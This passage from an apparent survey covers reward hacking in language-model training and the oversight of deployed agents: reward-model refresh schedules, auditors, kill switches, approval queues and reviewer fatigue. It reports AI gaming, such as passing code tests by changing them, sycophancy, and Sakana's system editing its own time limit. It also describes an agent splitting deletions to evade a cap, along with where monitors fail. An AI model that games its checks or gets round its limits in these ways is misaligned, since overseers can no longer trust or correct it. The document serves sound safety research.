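where A is the auditor's probability that the response is genuine, and γ is 2 or 3 depending on the task. With γ = 3, a response that the auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine keeps 73% of its score, and one at 20% keeps less than 1%.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Code gaming means passing visible tests without solving the problem, for example by changing the tests.

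| Training | Code gaming | Coding tasks solved | Sycophancy | Response length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% | 34.1% | 142 |
| Frozen reward model | 56.9% | 37.1% | 67.6% | 341 |
| Frozen reward model, with a penalty for drift | 43.7% | 34.8% | 53.8% | 261 |
| Reward model retrained once on the exploits | 32.3% | 36.8% | 43.1% | 184 |
| Frozen reward model with auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% | 36.4% | 157 |

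The auditor did better than retraining the reward model on the same exploits. Beigi and colleagues say this is because retraining is a one-time fix, while the auditor acts throughout training. But the auditor is also frozen in the second stage. Both it and the retrained reward model keep scoring new responses without learning from them, so refresh speed can't explain the difference between 32.3% and 18.4%.

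A more likely explanation is that the auditor uses information that the reward score leaves out. On 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses with high rewards, the reward model's average scores were almost equal, at 0.91 and 0.89. The auditor's averages were 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploitative ones.

An appendix reports results for different update schedules in the first stage. The last column is the probability that the auditor ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit, so guessing would score 0.5.

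| Policy updates per auditor update | Code gaming | Sycophancy | Response length in tokens | Auditor's ranking accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 24.1% | 40.6% | 174 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 18.4% | 36.4% | 157 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 19.2% | 36.1% | 160 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 22.2% | 38.2% | 167 | 0.79 |

The fastest schedule performed worst. Beigi and colleagues note that an auditor that learns too slowly misses new exploits, while one that learns too quickly gives the searching policy little useful feedback. If the policy makes no progress, it also gives the auditor fewer exploits to learn from.

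Results vary little around the optimum, and the figures have no error ranges. Other settings mattered about as much. Halving the store of old responses and making the averaged copy twice as fast each raised code gaming to 21.5%. Making the copy five times slower raised it only to 18.9%.

Beigi and colleagues consider it safe to freeze the auditor because ordinary training searches for exploits less aggressively than the first-stage policy does. That argument applies only to exploits similar to those the auditor trained on. The auditor's ranking accuracy was only 0.55 to 0.62 when it trained on code gaming and was tested on other exploits, or the reverse.

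### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, change the reward during the policy's main training run. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's latest responses with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward. It can add one penalty at a time, which is a short description of such a habit. A smaller model then checks every response against all current penalties, and the reward becomes

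reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

Training continues during this analysis. When a new penalty is ready, it takes effect with the next batch of responses. A penalty expires once no response in a step triggers it.

The policy, a model with 35 billion parameters, trained for 200 steps of 512 responses each. One task was to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the other was to write short stories. Benchmarks not used in training scored counselling from 1 to 6 and writing from 0 to 100.

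| | Counselling, reward model alone | Counselling, with penalties | Writing, reward model alone | Writing, with penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Benchmark, average over steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Benchmark, step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Reward model's score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

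With the reward model alone, the policy earned higher rewards but produced lower-quality text. About 60% of its counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties added, "Okay" spread in the same way until a penalty covered it.

Some decline remained even with penalties. Stopping early could also have given a developer part of the benefit, since the best checkpoint without penalties scored 3.69 in counselling, which closes two thirds of the gap between 3.39 and 3.84. But a developer needs a trustworthy benchmark to know when to stop, and the penalties also raised the best score.

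The model that wrote the penalties also judged both benchmarks, which could have biased the results. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models rate the same counselling conversations. They found gaps of 0.46 and 0.64 points at the end of training, compared with 0.45 from the original judge. The largest gain, 1.14 points, was on a criterion for natural replies without formulaic phrases, which is close to what many of the penalties describe. Clinical accuracy and competence rose by only 0.19.

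The reward changed less often than every five steps. Out of 40 opportunities, the method found 20 penalties for counselling, with one gap of 35 steps, and 15 for writing. It also removed a penalty for overly long stories too early. It added the penalty at step 25, let it expire, and had to add it again at step 45. The reward model still favoured long stories, so the policy went back to writing them once the penalty was gone, just as the coding agent would start skipping tests again if strictness fell to zero.

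Baldo and colleagues then tried to correct the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs of responses to the original 30,000 training pairs. In each new pair, one response had a penalised habit and the other did not. The new reward model's test accuracy was 78.6%, almost the same as the old one's 78.5%. When they trained a policy on it, quality again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Most of the habits they found this time were new.

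*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) found a related limit in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, where a repaired reward stopped working when the policy trained for much longer than it had during the repair. In a simulated pandemic, however, longer training improved the result. A repair fixes the mistakes in the reward that the policy has encountered so far, and a policy that trains for longer may encounter others.

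### Updating the reward at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model at every training step on mathematics problems. A rule-based checker compares final answers with the known solutions. On a test set, 96% of the responses it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones because it couldn't parse the rest. For each problem, the method takes a response that the checker accepts, uses an assistant model to turn it into a wrong one, and trains the reward model to score the correct version higher.

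They tested this on a Llama model with one billion parameters. The table gives its average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 24.8% |
| Checker alone | 42.2% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 42.7% |

Updating the reward model prevented a collapse, and the reward model's accuracy stayed close to 89.7% throughout training. But using the checker alone worked almost as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from the checker's independent information about which answers are correct. An overseer without such information could update just as often and gain much less.

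Wang and colleagues also conclude that models that generate their own rewards still need human preference data. They cite experiments in which such a model often failed to become a reliable evaluator.

### Moving targets

Frequent updates can also make the reward unstable, especially if the evaluator learns only from the policy's latest responses. In the example of brief and long answers, suppose β is 0.5, the student settles fully after each update, and the developer retrains the discriminator either on the student's latest responses or on equal shares of its responses from every round so far.

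| Round | Brief answers, discriminator trained on latest responses | Brief answers, discriminator trained on all rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 65% |
| 3 | almost 100% | 61% |
| 4 | almost 0% | 61% |

If each new discriminator is trained on only the latest responses, it corrects the student's last excess, and the student overshoots in the other direction. These swings grow whenever β is below 1. If each discriminator is trained on all responses, the student settles at 61%. It stays below the teacher's 80% because the KL penalty pulls it towards its original 20%.

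Taking smaller policy steps between discriminator updates would also prevent the swings, and the student would reach 61% without overshooting. Waiting for the policy to settle is therefore dangerous when an evaluator fully corrects for the latest behaviour, as it was for the overseer who kept retraining in the test-score game.

Ma and colleagues tested the effect of reusing old comparisons while keeping the discriminator's update rate fixed. They updated the discriminator at every step but replaced half of each batch with comparisons from earlier versions of the student. The student trained only on fresh responses. The discriminator's accuracy on fresh responses fell below chance six times during training without old comparisons and once with them. Using old comparisons also raised the students' scores on chat benchmarks by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points for the same amount of discriminator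 training.

Old comparisons also make the reward less accurate for the current student. Ma and colleagues show that including them reduces the total error only if it lowers the variance by more than the square of the bias it adds. An overseer that tracks a drifting agent with a running average has the same tradeoff between lag and noise.

### Noisy labels

Human preferences add another source of noise. Suppose people prefer brief answers 55% of the time. Long answers would still win a majority in about one in six batches of 64 comparisons. With 25,600 comparisons this would practically never happen, because the standard error is only 0.3 percentage points. A reward model trained only on the latest small batch would therefore often switch which style it scores higher.

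A developer can refresh the reward model often without losing what it learned from old labels. If each new batch changes the model only a little, the model still reflects thousands of earlier comparisons. A small, constant step size leaves some scatter and bias in the model, but far less than refitting it on each batch alone.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) compared several schedules on a 9-billion-parameter model. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated up to 200,000 human choices, in batches of 64. One schedule collected all the choices on the original policy's responses, then trained a reward model and the policy once. Another retrained both from their starting points after every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, using all the choices collected so far. A third adjusted both slightly after every batch.

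Both versions with refreshes did much better than the one without. Asghari and colleagues add that more frequent retraining works better but eventually takes too much computation. Small continuous adjustments avoid this problem.

In their headline result, fewer than 20,000 choices matched what the version without refreshes achieved with 200,000. This result came from a fourth version, which also estimated the reward model's uncertainty and selected comparisons where it was greatest, so the tenfold saving can't be attributed to refresh speed alone.

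Continuous updates also caused a problem in earlier algorithms of this type, whose performance collapsed after some number of batches. Smaller learning steps only delayed the collapse, and they reduced the final performance. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the policy's learning signal.

### Exploits that a refresh misses

A refresh can correct only what someone has noticed. The method of Baldo and colleagues samples 32 responses, two for each of 16 prompts, and can penalise a habit only if it appears in responses to at least two prompts. Suppose the habit occurs independently in each response, and the model that reads the responses always recognises it.

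| Share of responses with the habit | Chance of finding it in one review | Average wait with reviews every 5 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4% | 127 steps |
| 5% | 47% | 11 steps |
| 10% | 84% | 6 steps |

This suits habits that do harm only when they are common, such as opening every reply in the same way, but not rare and serious faults. Reading 320 responses every 50 steps would take the same effort, and if the rule stayed at two prompts, it would find a habit present in 1% of responses about 83% of the time. Reviewing a larger sample less often can therefore find rare exploits sooner.

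Very frequent checks can also miss gradual change. *Modification-Considering Value Learning* describes a method that predicts how an update would change the policy and rejects updates that lead to harmful behaviour. A variant that compared the policy before and after a single training step did not reliably prevent hacking. The policy changed only after the critic had begun to assign the new behaviour a higher value, and by then the reward model also scored it favourably. Comparisons over more steps worked better because they showed the eventual change in behaviour.

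Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't act before a habit appears in the policy's responses. It also can't penalise faults that the reading model doesn't recognise, and more frequent reviews would not change that.

### Which experiments vary the speed?

Most of these experiments compare a refreshed reward with a frozen one and leave the refresh interval fixed.

| Study | When the reward or auditor changes | Is speed the only difference? |
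| --- | --- | --- |
| Wolf and colleagues | every 6,000 policy steps | speed never varies |
| Baldo and colleagues | reviews every 5 steps | speed never varies |
| Hong and colleagues | never, or at every step | no, the updates also add information from the checker |
| *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* | never, or throughout training | no, the two versions also differ in how they train the discriminator at the start |
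| Asghari and colleagues | never, every 25,600 choices, or every 64 | no, the algorithms also differ |
| Beigi and colleagues | every 3, 5, 7 or 10 policy updates | yes, but only before the final training stage |

Beigi and colleagues come closest to identifying the best refresh interval, and their results favour a middle speed. But they tested a narrow range of speeds, and their comparison ends before the ordinary policy begins to train. The other studies provide good evidence that some refreshing is better than none when the reward model has exploitable errors, but they don't identify the best interval.

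A cleaner experiment would compare refreshing the reward every 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 steps, with the same number of labels, the same learning algorithm and the same total policy training for every schedule. It would measure quality with a judge not used in training. It would also vary how long old labels influence the reward model, because this may greatly change the effect of frequent refreshes.

### Refresh schedules in practice

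In 2022 and 2023, published schedules for updating reward models followed the pace of human labelling. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their preference models and policies about once a week with new human comparisons. Meta's Llama 2 paper (2023) also describes weekly batches of human preferences, which the company used to train a series of improved reward and chat models.

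More recent practice varies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes production training as ongoing, with developers repeatedly updating the preference data, evaluation prompts, safety policies and reward models. Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer runs more than 30 times as often as a weekly one, which is possible because nobody has to label responses by hand.

That cycle updates the policy's weights, however, and not what the reward measures, which changed only when Cursor's engineers noticed a problem.

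The interval in days is also a poor measure of how far the policy moves between refreshes. In these experiments, frozen rewards began to fail after about 120 to 400 training steps, and Hong and colleagues reported the earliest collapse. Step and batch sizes differ between systems, so these numbers don't transfer directly. A developer can still run a short trial with a frozen reward, find the step at which an independent measure of quality starts to fall, and schedule the first refresh well before that step.

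## Supervising an agent while it works

An agent reads the result of each action before choosing the next, so its behaviour can change within minutes even though its weights stay fixed. An overseer who wants to correct the agent during a task must either respond about as quickly or restrict in advance what the agent can do.

### One task from plan to audit

Suppose a company asks an agent to merge duplicate records in its customer database. The agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls the harness. The harness determines which tools the model can use, runs the tool calls, stores the agent's notes, and can hold a call until someone approves it.

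The agent mistakenly decides to treat records with the same email address as duplicates, even though some couples share an address. The table follows this mistake through the task, with illustrative times.

| Stage | What the agent does | What an overseer can do | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | decides to match records by email address | read and change the plan | minutes, once per task |
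| Tool call | proposes a command that deletes 40 records | allow or block the command | under a second for an automatic rule, minutes for a person |
| Result | reads that the database has deleted 40 records | compare the deleted names with the ones that remain | seconds for an automatic monitor |
| Memory update | notes that matching by email works | test the note before the harness saves it | seconds to minutes |
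| Next action | runs the command on the next batch | pause the agent or change its instructions | seconds to minutes |
| Afterwards | reports that the task is complete | reconstruct the work from the logs | hours to weeks |

A person who reads the plan could catch the mistake before the agent deletes anything, but a rule that checks only the size of each deletion would not catch it.

### Adapting without training

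The model's weights determine how likely each action is, given the text the model has in front of it. The weights stay the same during the task, but the text grows:

next action ~ π( · | goal, rules, notes, actions and results so far)

Here π is the fixed model. Zhu and Cai cite Reflexion, an early system that kept written feedback on its failures and used it to improve later attempts without updating its weights.

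An agent can also find a way around a limit. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* describes a 2024 case in which the company Sakana AI was testing a system that automates research. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, though either change would have removed the error.

In the same year, Alexander Pan and colleagues named this kind of behaviour in-context reward hacking. In one of their examples, an agent that has to increase engagement on Twitter retrieves its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. They argued that tests on fixed sets of prompts miss such behaviour because the agent in those tests never reacts to the effects of its own output.

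Stored notes can make these changes outlast the task. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab found that when agents improve through experience, their memories of particular incidents can make them less safe. In the database example, if staff restored the deleted customer records but left the agent's note in place, the agent would make the same mistake on its next task. A full correction has to restore the agent's memory as well as the data, which is possible only if the harness saves earlier versions of both. Tencent Cloud's Agent Runtime instead clears the memory at the end of each session, which removes useful lessons along with bad ones.

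This kind of change is also a problem for regulators. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act tacitly assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment. An agent that passed its tests with an empty memory may behave differently two months later.

### Actions before a correction

The number of actions an agent takes before a correction arrives is the delay divided by the time per action. An agent that acts every 5 seconds takes 120 actions during a 10-minute delay. If every fourth action deletes 40 customer records, the agent deletes 1,200 records in that time.

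The delay includes the time to notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the agent. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Control Room* that a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. An agent that acts every 5 seconds could take up to seven more actions in that time.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how the system stops a job. A monitor sends the job's identifier to the central system. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The 35-second delay occurs because this software temporarily stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate. If the central system fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default. The system covers all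 of OpenAI's frontier-model research, while the company's public products have separate shutdown arrangements.

Deciding to stop an agent can take much longer than stopping it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged process if its staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false. At one action every five seconds, an agent that kept running for those 30 minutes would take 360 actions, and an instant stop would prevent only the last seven. For serious risks, OpenAI's monitor can pause the job without waiting for staff.

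Cutting off the model's output doesn't end a script that the agent has already started, and it doesn't undo earlier actions.

### Approval, live monitoring and audit

Whether an overseer can still reverse a harm depends on the delay. A company can cancel a queued payment until the bank processes it, and restore a deleted file until the backup expires. It can't take back an email once someone has read it. The table compares four arrangements for an agent that acts every 5 seconds.

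| Method | Delay | Actions before a correction | What the overseer can still reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before the action | the agent waits for an answer | 0 | nothing needs reversing if the reviewer spots the problem |
| Automatic monitor that stops the agent | 5 seconds to detect, up to 35 to stop | up to 8 | deletions with a backup and queued payments, but not sent emails |
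| Person who checks the log every 10 minutes and reacts at once | up to 10 minutes | up to 120 | deletions with a backup, and payments still in the queue |
| Audit the next day | 24 hours | up to 17,280 | changes that have a backup and that nobody has yet relied on |

An overseer can also make more harms reversible. If the harness holds outgoing emails for 15 minutes, an overseer who checks every 10 minutes has time to cancel them. Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions into chunks that staff can reverse as a unit. This helps when later actions depend on earlier ones, because reversing only an early one could leave the data inconsistent.

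Requiring **approval** prevents the most harm but slows the agent. If a reviewer takes two minutes to answer, asking about every action stretches each 5-second step to 125 seconds. Asking about one action in 50 raises the average to 7.4 seconds and spares reviewers the fatigue of constant requests. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks selectively. It requests confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

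A reviewer who sees one action at a time can miss a harmful pattern. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude lost money over a month, partly because it gave employees steep discounts when they asked, without detecting that they were exploiting it. A manager might have approved each discount as harmless. A monitor that tracked the total cost of the discounts could have caught the problem earlier.

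Live monitoring depends on information that a person can take in quickly. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer. At 240 words a minute, a person would need 30 minutes to read them, during which an agent acting every 5 seconds would take another 360 actions. Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing only the cues that help a person recognise a serious problem in time to act.

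One example comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests coding agents on videos of fruit flies. One task is to label when a walking fly's leg is on the ground and when it is in the air. The lead researcher first plots the positions of a left and a right leg. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't follow this pattern, he can see within seconds that the data are wrong.

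Some errors don't show up in the plot. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible. The team also examined finished runs instead of watching agents live, so the fieldwork suggests what a useful live cue might look like but doesn't show how well people would use it.

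**Auditing** can reveal mistakes that don't show in the output. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to compare the flies' speed with a light on and off. The correct method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent used one fly to represent the group, and by chance its answer fell within the accepted range. An automatic check passed the answer within moments. The team discovered the shortcut only by reconstructing the agent's steps.

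An audit like this comes too late for the task it examines but can improve the rules for the next one. It requires a record that the agent didn't write, since Passi and Singh warn that a model's account of its own reasoning is often incomplete or wrong. Zhu and Cai similarly recommend checking the state of the files or database instead of asking the model whether it succeeded.

### Fast limits and slow revisions

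A common solution is to divide supervision by speed, as in cascade control. Automatic checks apply limits to irreversible actions before they run, and people later revise those limits based on the logs.

For the database agent, the harness might block any command that deletes more than 100 records. Each week, staff could review the blocked commands and a sample of the allowed ones, and adjust the limit. But the agent adapts within minutes. If the harness blocks a deletion of 500 records, the agent may split it into five deletions of 100, all of which the harness will allow.

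A cap on the total number of records an agent can delete each day limits how many it can delete between reviews. With a cap of 100 a day, the agent can delete at most 700 records between weekly reviews. This limit doesn't depend on how fast the agent acts or adapts, so the people revising the cap can work slowly. They still have to choose the right quantity to cap, because a limit on deletions wouldn't stop the agent from overwriting records with false data.

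Passi and Singh describe similar limits that a user can set before the task begins, covering folders, outside services, computing time and the number of tool calls. Sakana's experience shows why such limits should be kept where the agent can't edit them. OpenAI applies this principle by containing research models in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

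An overseer can also slow the agent down while investigating. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework recommends increasingly strong responses, from reducing the rate of tool calls and isolating sensitive resources to shutting the agent down permanently. An agent limited to one action a minute takes 10 actions during a 10-minute wait for a reviewer, instead of 120. This limits harm as much as a reviewer who responds 12 times faster would, and the task can continue if the alarm is false.

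### An agent that asks

Fixed limits suit dangers that someone can specify in advance. For other cases, the agent could learn when to ask for help. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game between an agent and a human. At each step, a pretrained policy that neither player can change proposes an action. The agent chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and at the same time the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee".

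| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent plays | the action runs | the action runs |
| Agent asks | the action runs | the human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The human can't override an agent that acts without asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible, so safety depends on the agent's incentive to ask.

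Their main guarantee concerns an agent that stops asking in some situation because it benefits from doing so. It assumes that the game has a potential, Φ. When either player changes its own policy, its expected total reward changes by exactly as much as Φ does. The human's total reward can also include a part U that depends only on the agent's policy. When the agent switches from asking to playing,

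change in the human's total = change in Φ + change in U

If the agent gains from the switch, Φ rises by the same amount. The second assumption, called ask-burden, is that U does not fall when the agent asks less, so the human can't lose from a switch that benefits the agent. For example, if the agent gains 2 and U rises by 0.5, the human gains 2.5. But if the human learned something valuable from the questions, U might fall by 3. The assumption would then fail, and the human would lose 1.

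The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the two players the same reward. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The guarantee then follows almost automatically, because anything that benefits the agent also benefits the human. Defining which actions are unsafe is the difficult part. If the definition omits a harmful action, both players learn to save effort by letting it through.

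Small differences between the players' rewards can also add up over a long task. If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, and the players discount future rewards by a factor of γ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent gains from asking less. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 4, or 400 times κ.

In this game, the overseer and the agent can learn at the same speed and still approach an equilibrium, because each improvement by either one raises the same function Φ.

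Overman and Bayati first tested this on a simulated grid, where they added lava to the paths the pretrained policy had learned. The human could only replace dangerous moves with random safe ones. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. The share of steps on which the agent asked or the human oversaw fell from about half to 28%.

The second test used 144 simulated tasks with tools such as email, payment services and smart locks. One language model played the agent and another played the human, each with 30 billion parameters. After training, the agent asked the human in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. The model playing the human chose to oversee in 99.8% of risky situations and 2.7% of safe ones.

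This shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but the conditions were favourable. The scenarios specified in advance which situations were risky, oversight always led to a safe next step, and no real people took part. Timing would also be harder in practice, since a person who looks every 10 minutes will miss most requests from an agent that acts every 5 seconds. In the game, an action still runs if the agent asks and nobody is overseeing. A practical version would have to hold the action until someone answered, which would make it a form of approval in which the agent chooses when to ask.

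### Caution that adjusts after each action

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, also propose a method that doesn't rely on the agent to ask. In Calibrated Collective Oversight, the agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each one is. The options always include a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, then score every option. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and the fallback's. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

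usefulness − λ × penalty

where λ is the level of caution. After each action, it updates λ:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the tolerated violation rate, and η is the correction size. This is a step-by-step version of the overseer's equation in the strictness model, with λ as a running total of violations above the tolerated rate.

With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. So 19 safe actions offset one violation, which corresponds to a violation rate of one in 20.

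Suppose the agent rates a thorough code change at 1 and the fallback at 0.25, and the thorough change has a penalty of 2. The system chooses the thorough change when λ is below 0.375. If λ starts at zero, two violations in a row raise it to 0.57 and the system switches to the fallback. After 14 safe actions, λ is low enough for the system to choose the thorough change again.

If λ starts at zero, the number of violations in n actions is at most

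αn + λ_max/η + D + 1

where λ_max is the level at which the system always chooses the fallback, and D is the longest delay, in actions, before the system learns of a violation. With λ_max = 3 and the settings above, the limit for 10,000 actions is 511 violations if feedback is immediate. A 10-minute delay at one action every 5 seconds makes D equal to 120 and raises the limit to 631. The delay adds at most 120 violations to the limit however long the agent runs. It can make λ swing, but violations stop whenever λ is above λ_max.

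The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. It requires the fallback to be harmless and the overseers to score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback. It also requires someone to detect violations. If a monitor detects only half of them, the system can hold the detected rate at 5% while the true rate is 10%, which is the same failure as a blind spot in the strictness model.

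Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. A coding agent wrote three patches for each issue, with different limits on the number of steps. For about half the issues, the researchers secretly instructed the agent to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The shortest patch was the fallback. Ten copies of a weaker model scored each patch, and each copy also saw four random files from the project.

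| Setting | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of flaws close to each target, but it gave up many solved issues. With a 5% target, it kept only about an eighth of the improvement that the thorough patches offered over the fallback. About 45% of the thorough patches had no planted flaw, so overseers that could reliably recognise the flaws would have allowed many more thorough patches.

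The experiment also gave the system immediate and correct feedback, because the researchers knew which patches contained flaws. In practice, a company might discover a security flaw months later. By then, λ could have fallen after thousands of actions that only appeared safe.

In a second test, an agent played text-based games in which some choices are unethical. In one game, the violation rate was 21.5% without oversight and 10.9% with a target of 10%. The average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2%. It probably exceeded the target because each run had only 100 steps, so the early violations still counted heavily.

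Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls an average. If an agent acts every 5 seconds, a 1% target allows about 170 violations a day, which may be acceptable for minor coding errors but not for deleted customer records.

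## How often people should review

When a monitor flags an agent's action, or the harness holds one for approval, a person usually has to decide what happens next. People can finish a limited number of reviews an hour, and review less well when they are tired or out of practice. Asking them to review more often can therefore make oversight worse.

### The review queue

Suppose a reviewer can finish 20 cases an hour on average and takes them in order of arrival. In the simplest queueing model, the gaps between arrivals and the review times both follow exponential distributions. The average time from a case's arrival to its finished review is then

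1/(μ − λ)

hours, where μ is the number of cases the reviewer can finish per hour and λ is the number that arrive.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a finished review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour |
| 19.8 | 99% | 5 hours |
| 21 | 100% | keeps growing |

Cases arrive in clusters, so the reviewer needs spare capacity to clear them. A reviewer who handles 20 cases an hour has almost none when 19.8 arrive. If 19 cases arrive each hour, missing one eight-hour day leaves 152 cases waiting. The reviewer can then reduce the backlog by only one case an hour, so clearing it takes 19 working days, compared with one day if 10 cases arrive each hour.

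Sending more cases to review can therefore slow every correction. Suppose a safety team makes its monitor more sensitive, which raises flagged cases from 18 an hour to 19.8. Half of the original 18 are real faults, but only a tenth of the extra ones are. The team now finds 9.18 faults an hour instead of 9, but each one continues for five hours instead of half an hour. At any moment, about 46 faults are waiting for correction, up from 4.5. The change reduces harm only if the extra faults would otherwise have continued for more than 230 hours.

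There are several ways to shorten the wait without hiring anyone:

- **Sampling.** If the reviewer checks a random half of the 19.8 cases, the average wait falls to 6 minutes. Nobody corrects the faults in the other half, so this works best when the purpose is to estimate a failure rate and fix its cause.
- **Risk ranking.** If the riskiest tenth of cases go to the front of the queue, they take about 6 minutes and the rest about 5.5 hours. A serious case that the ranking misjudges waits longer than it would have without ranking.
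- **Batching.** If the reviewer can check ten related cases together in 20 minutes instead of 30, the average falls to at most 1.2 hours, including the time the batch takes to fill. If reading them together saves no time, batching only adds delay.

### What reviewers miss

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Most of these requests may be harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

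Frequent requests can make people less responsive. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Jessica Ancker and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 primary care clinicians responded to computer reminders. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. Repeated reminders also lowered acceptance, but a heavier workload alone had no clear effect. This suggests that removing duplicate requests may help more than giving reviewers fewer cases.

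People also check less when a machine is usually right. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation was wrong or silent, even though they had the information to catch the problem. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to report, while students without one missed 3% of the same events.

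Rare faults are easier to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers of an agent's work behaved the same way, they would miss 35 of the 500 faults in 1,000 cases at the higher rate, and 3 of the 10 at the lower rate. Making 50 times fewer mistakes would therefore reduce the number missed by a factor of only about 12. Reading code or plans differs from searching images, so the real numbers could be quite different.

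Reviewers can also lose the skills they need. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the decline.

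### Protecting the reviewer

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

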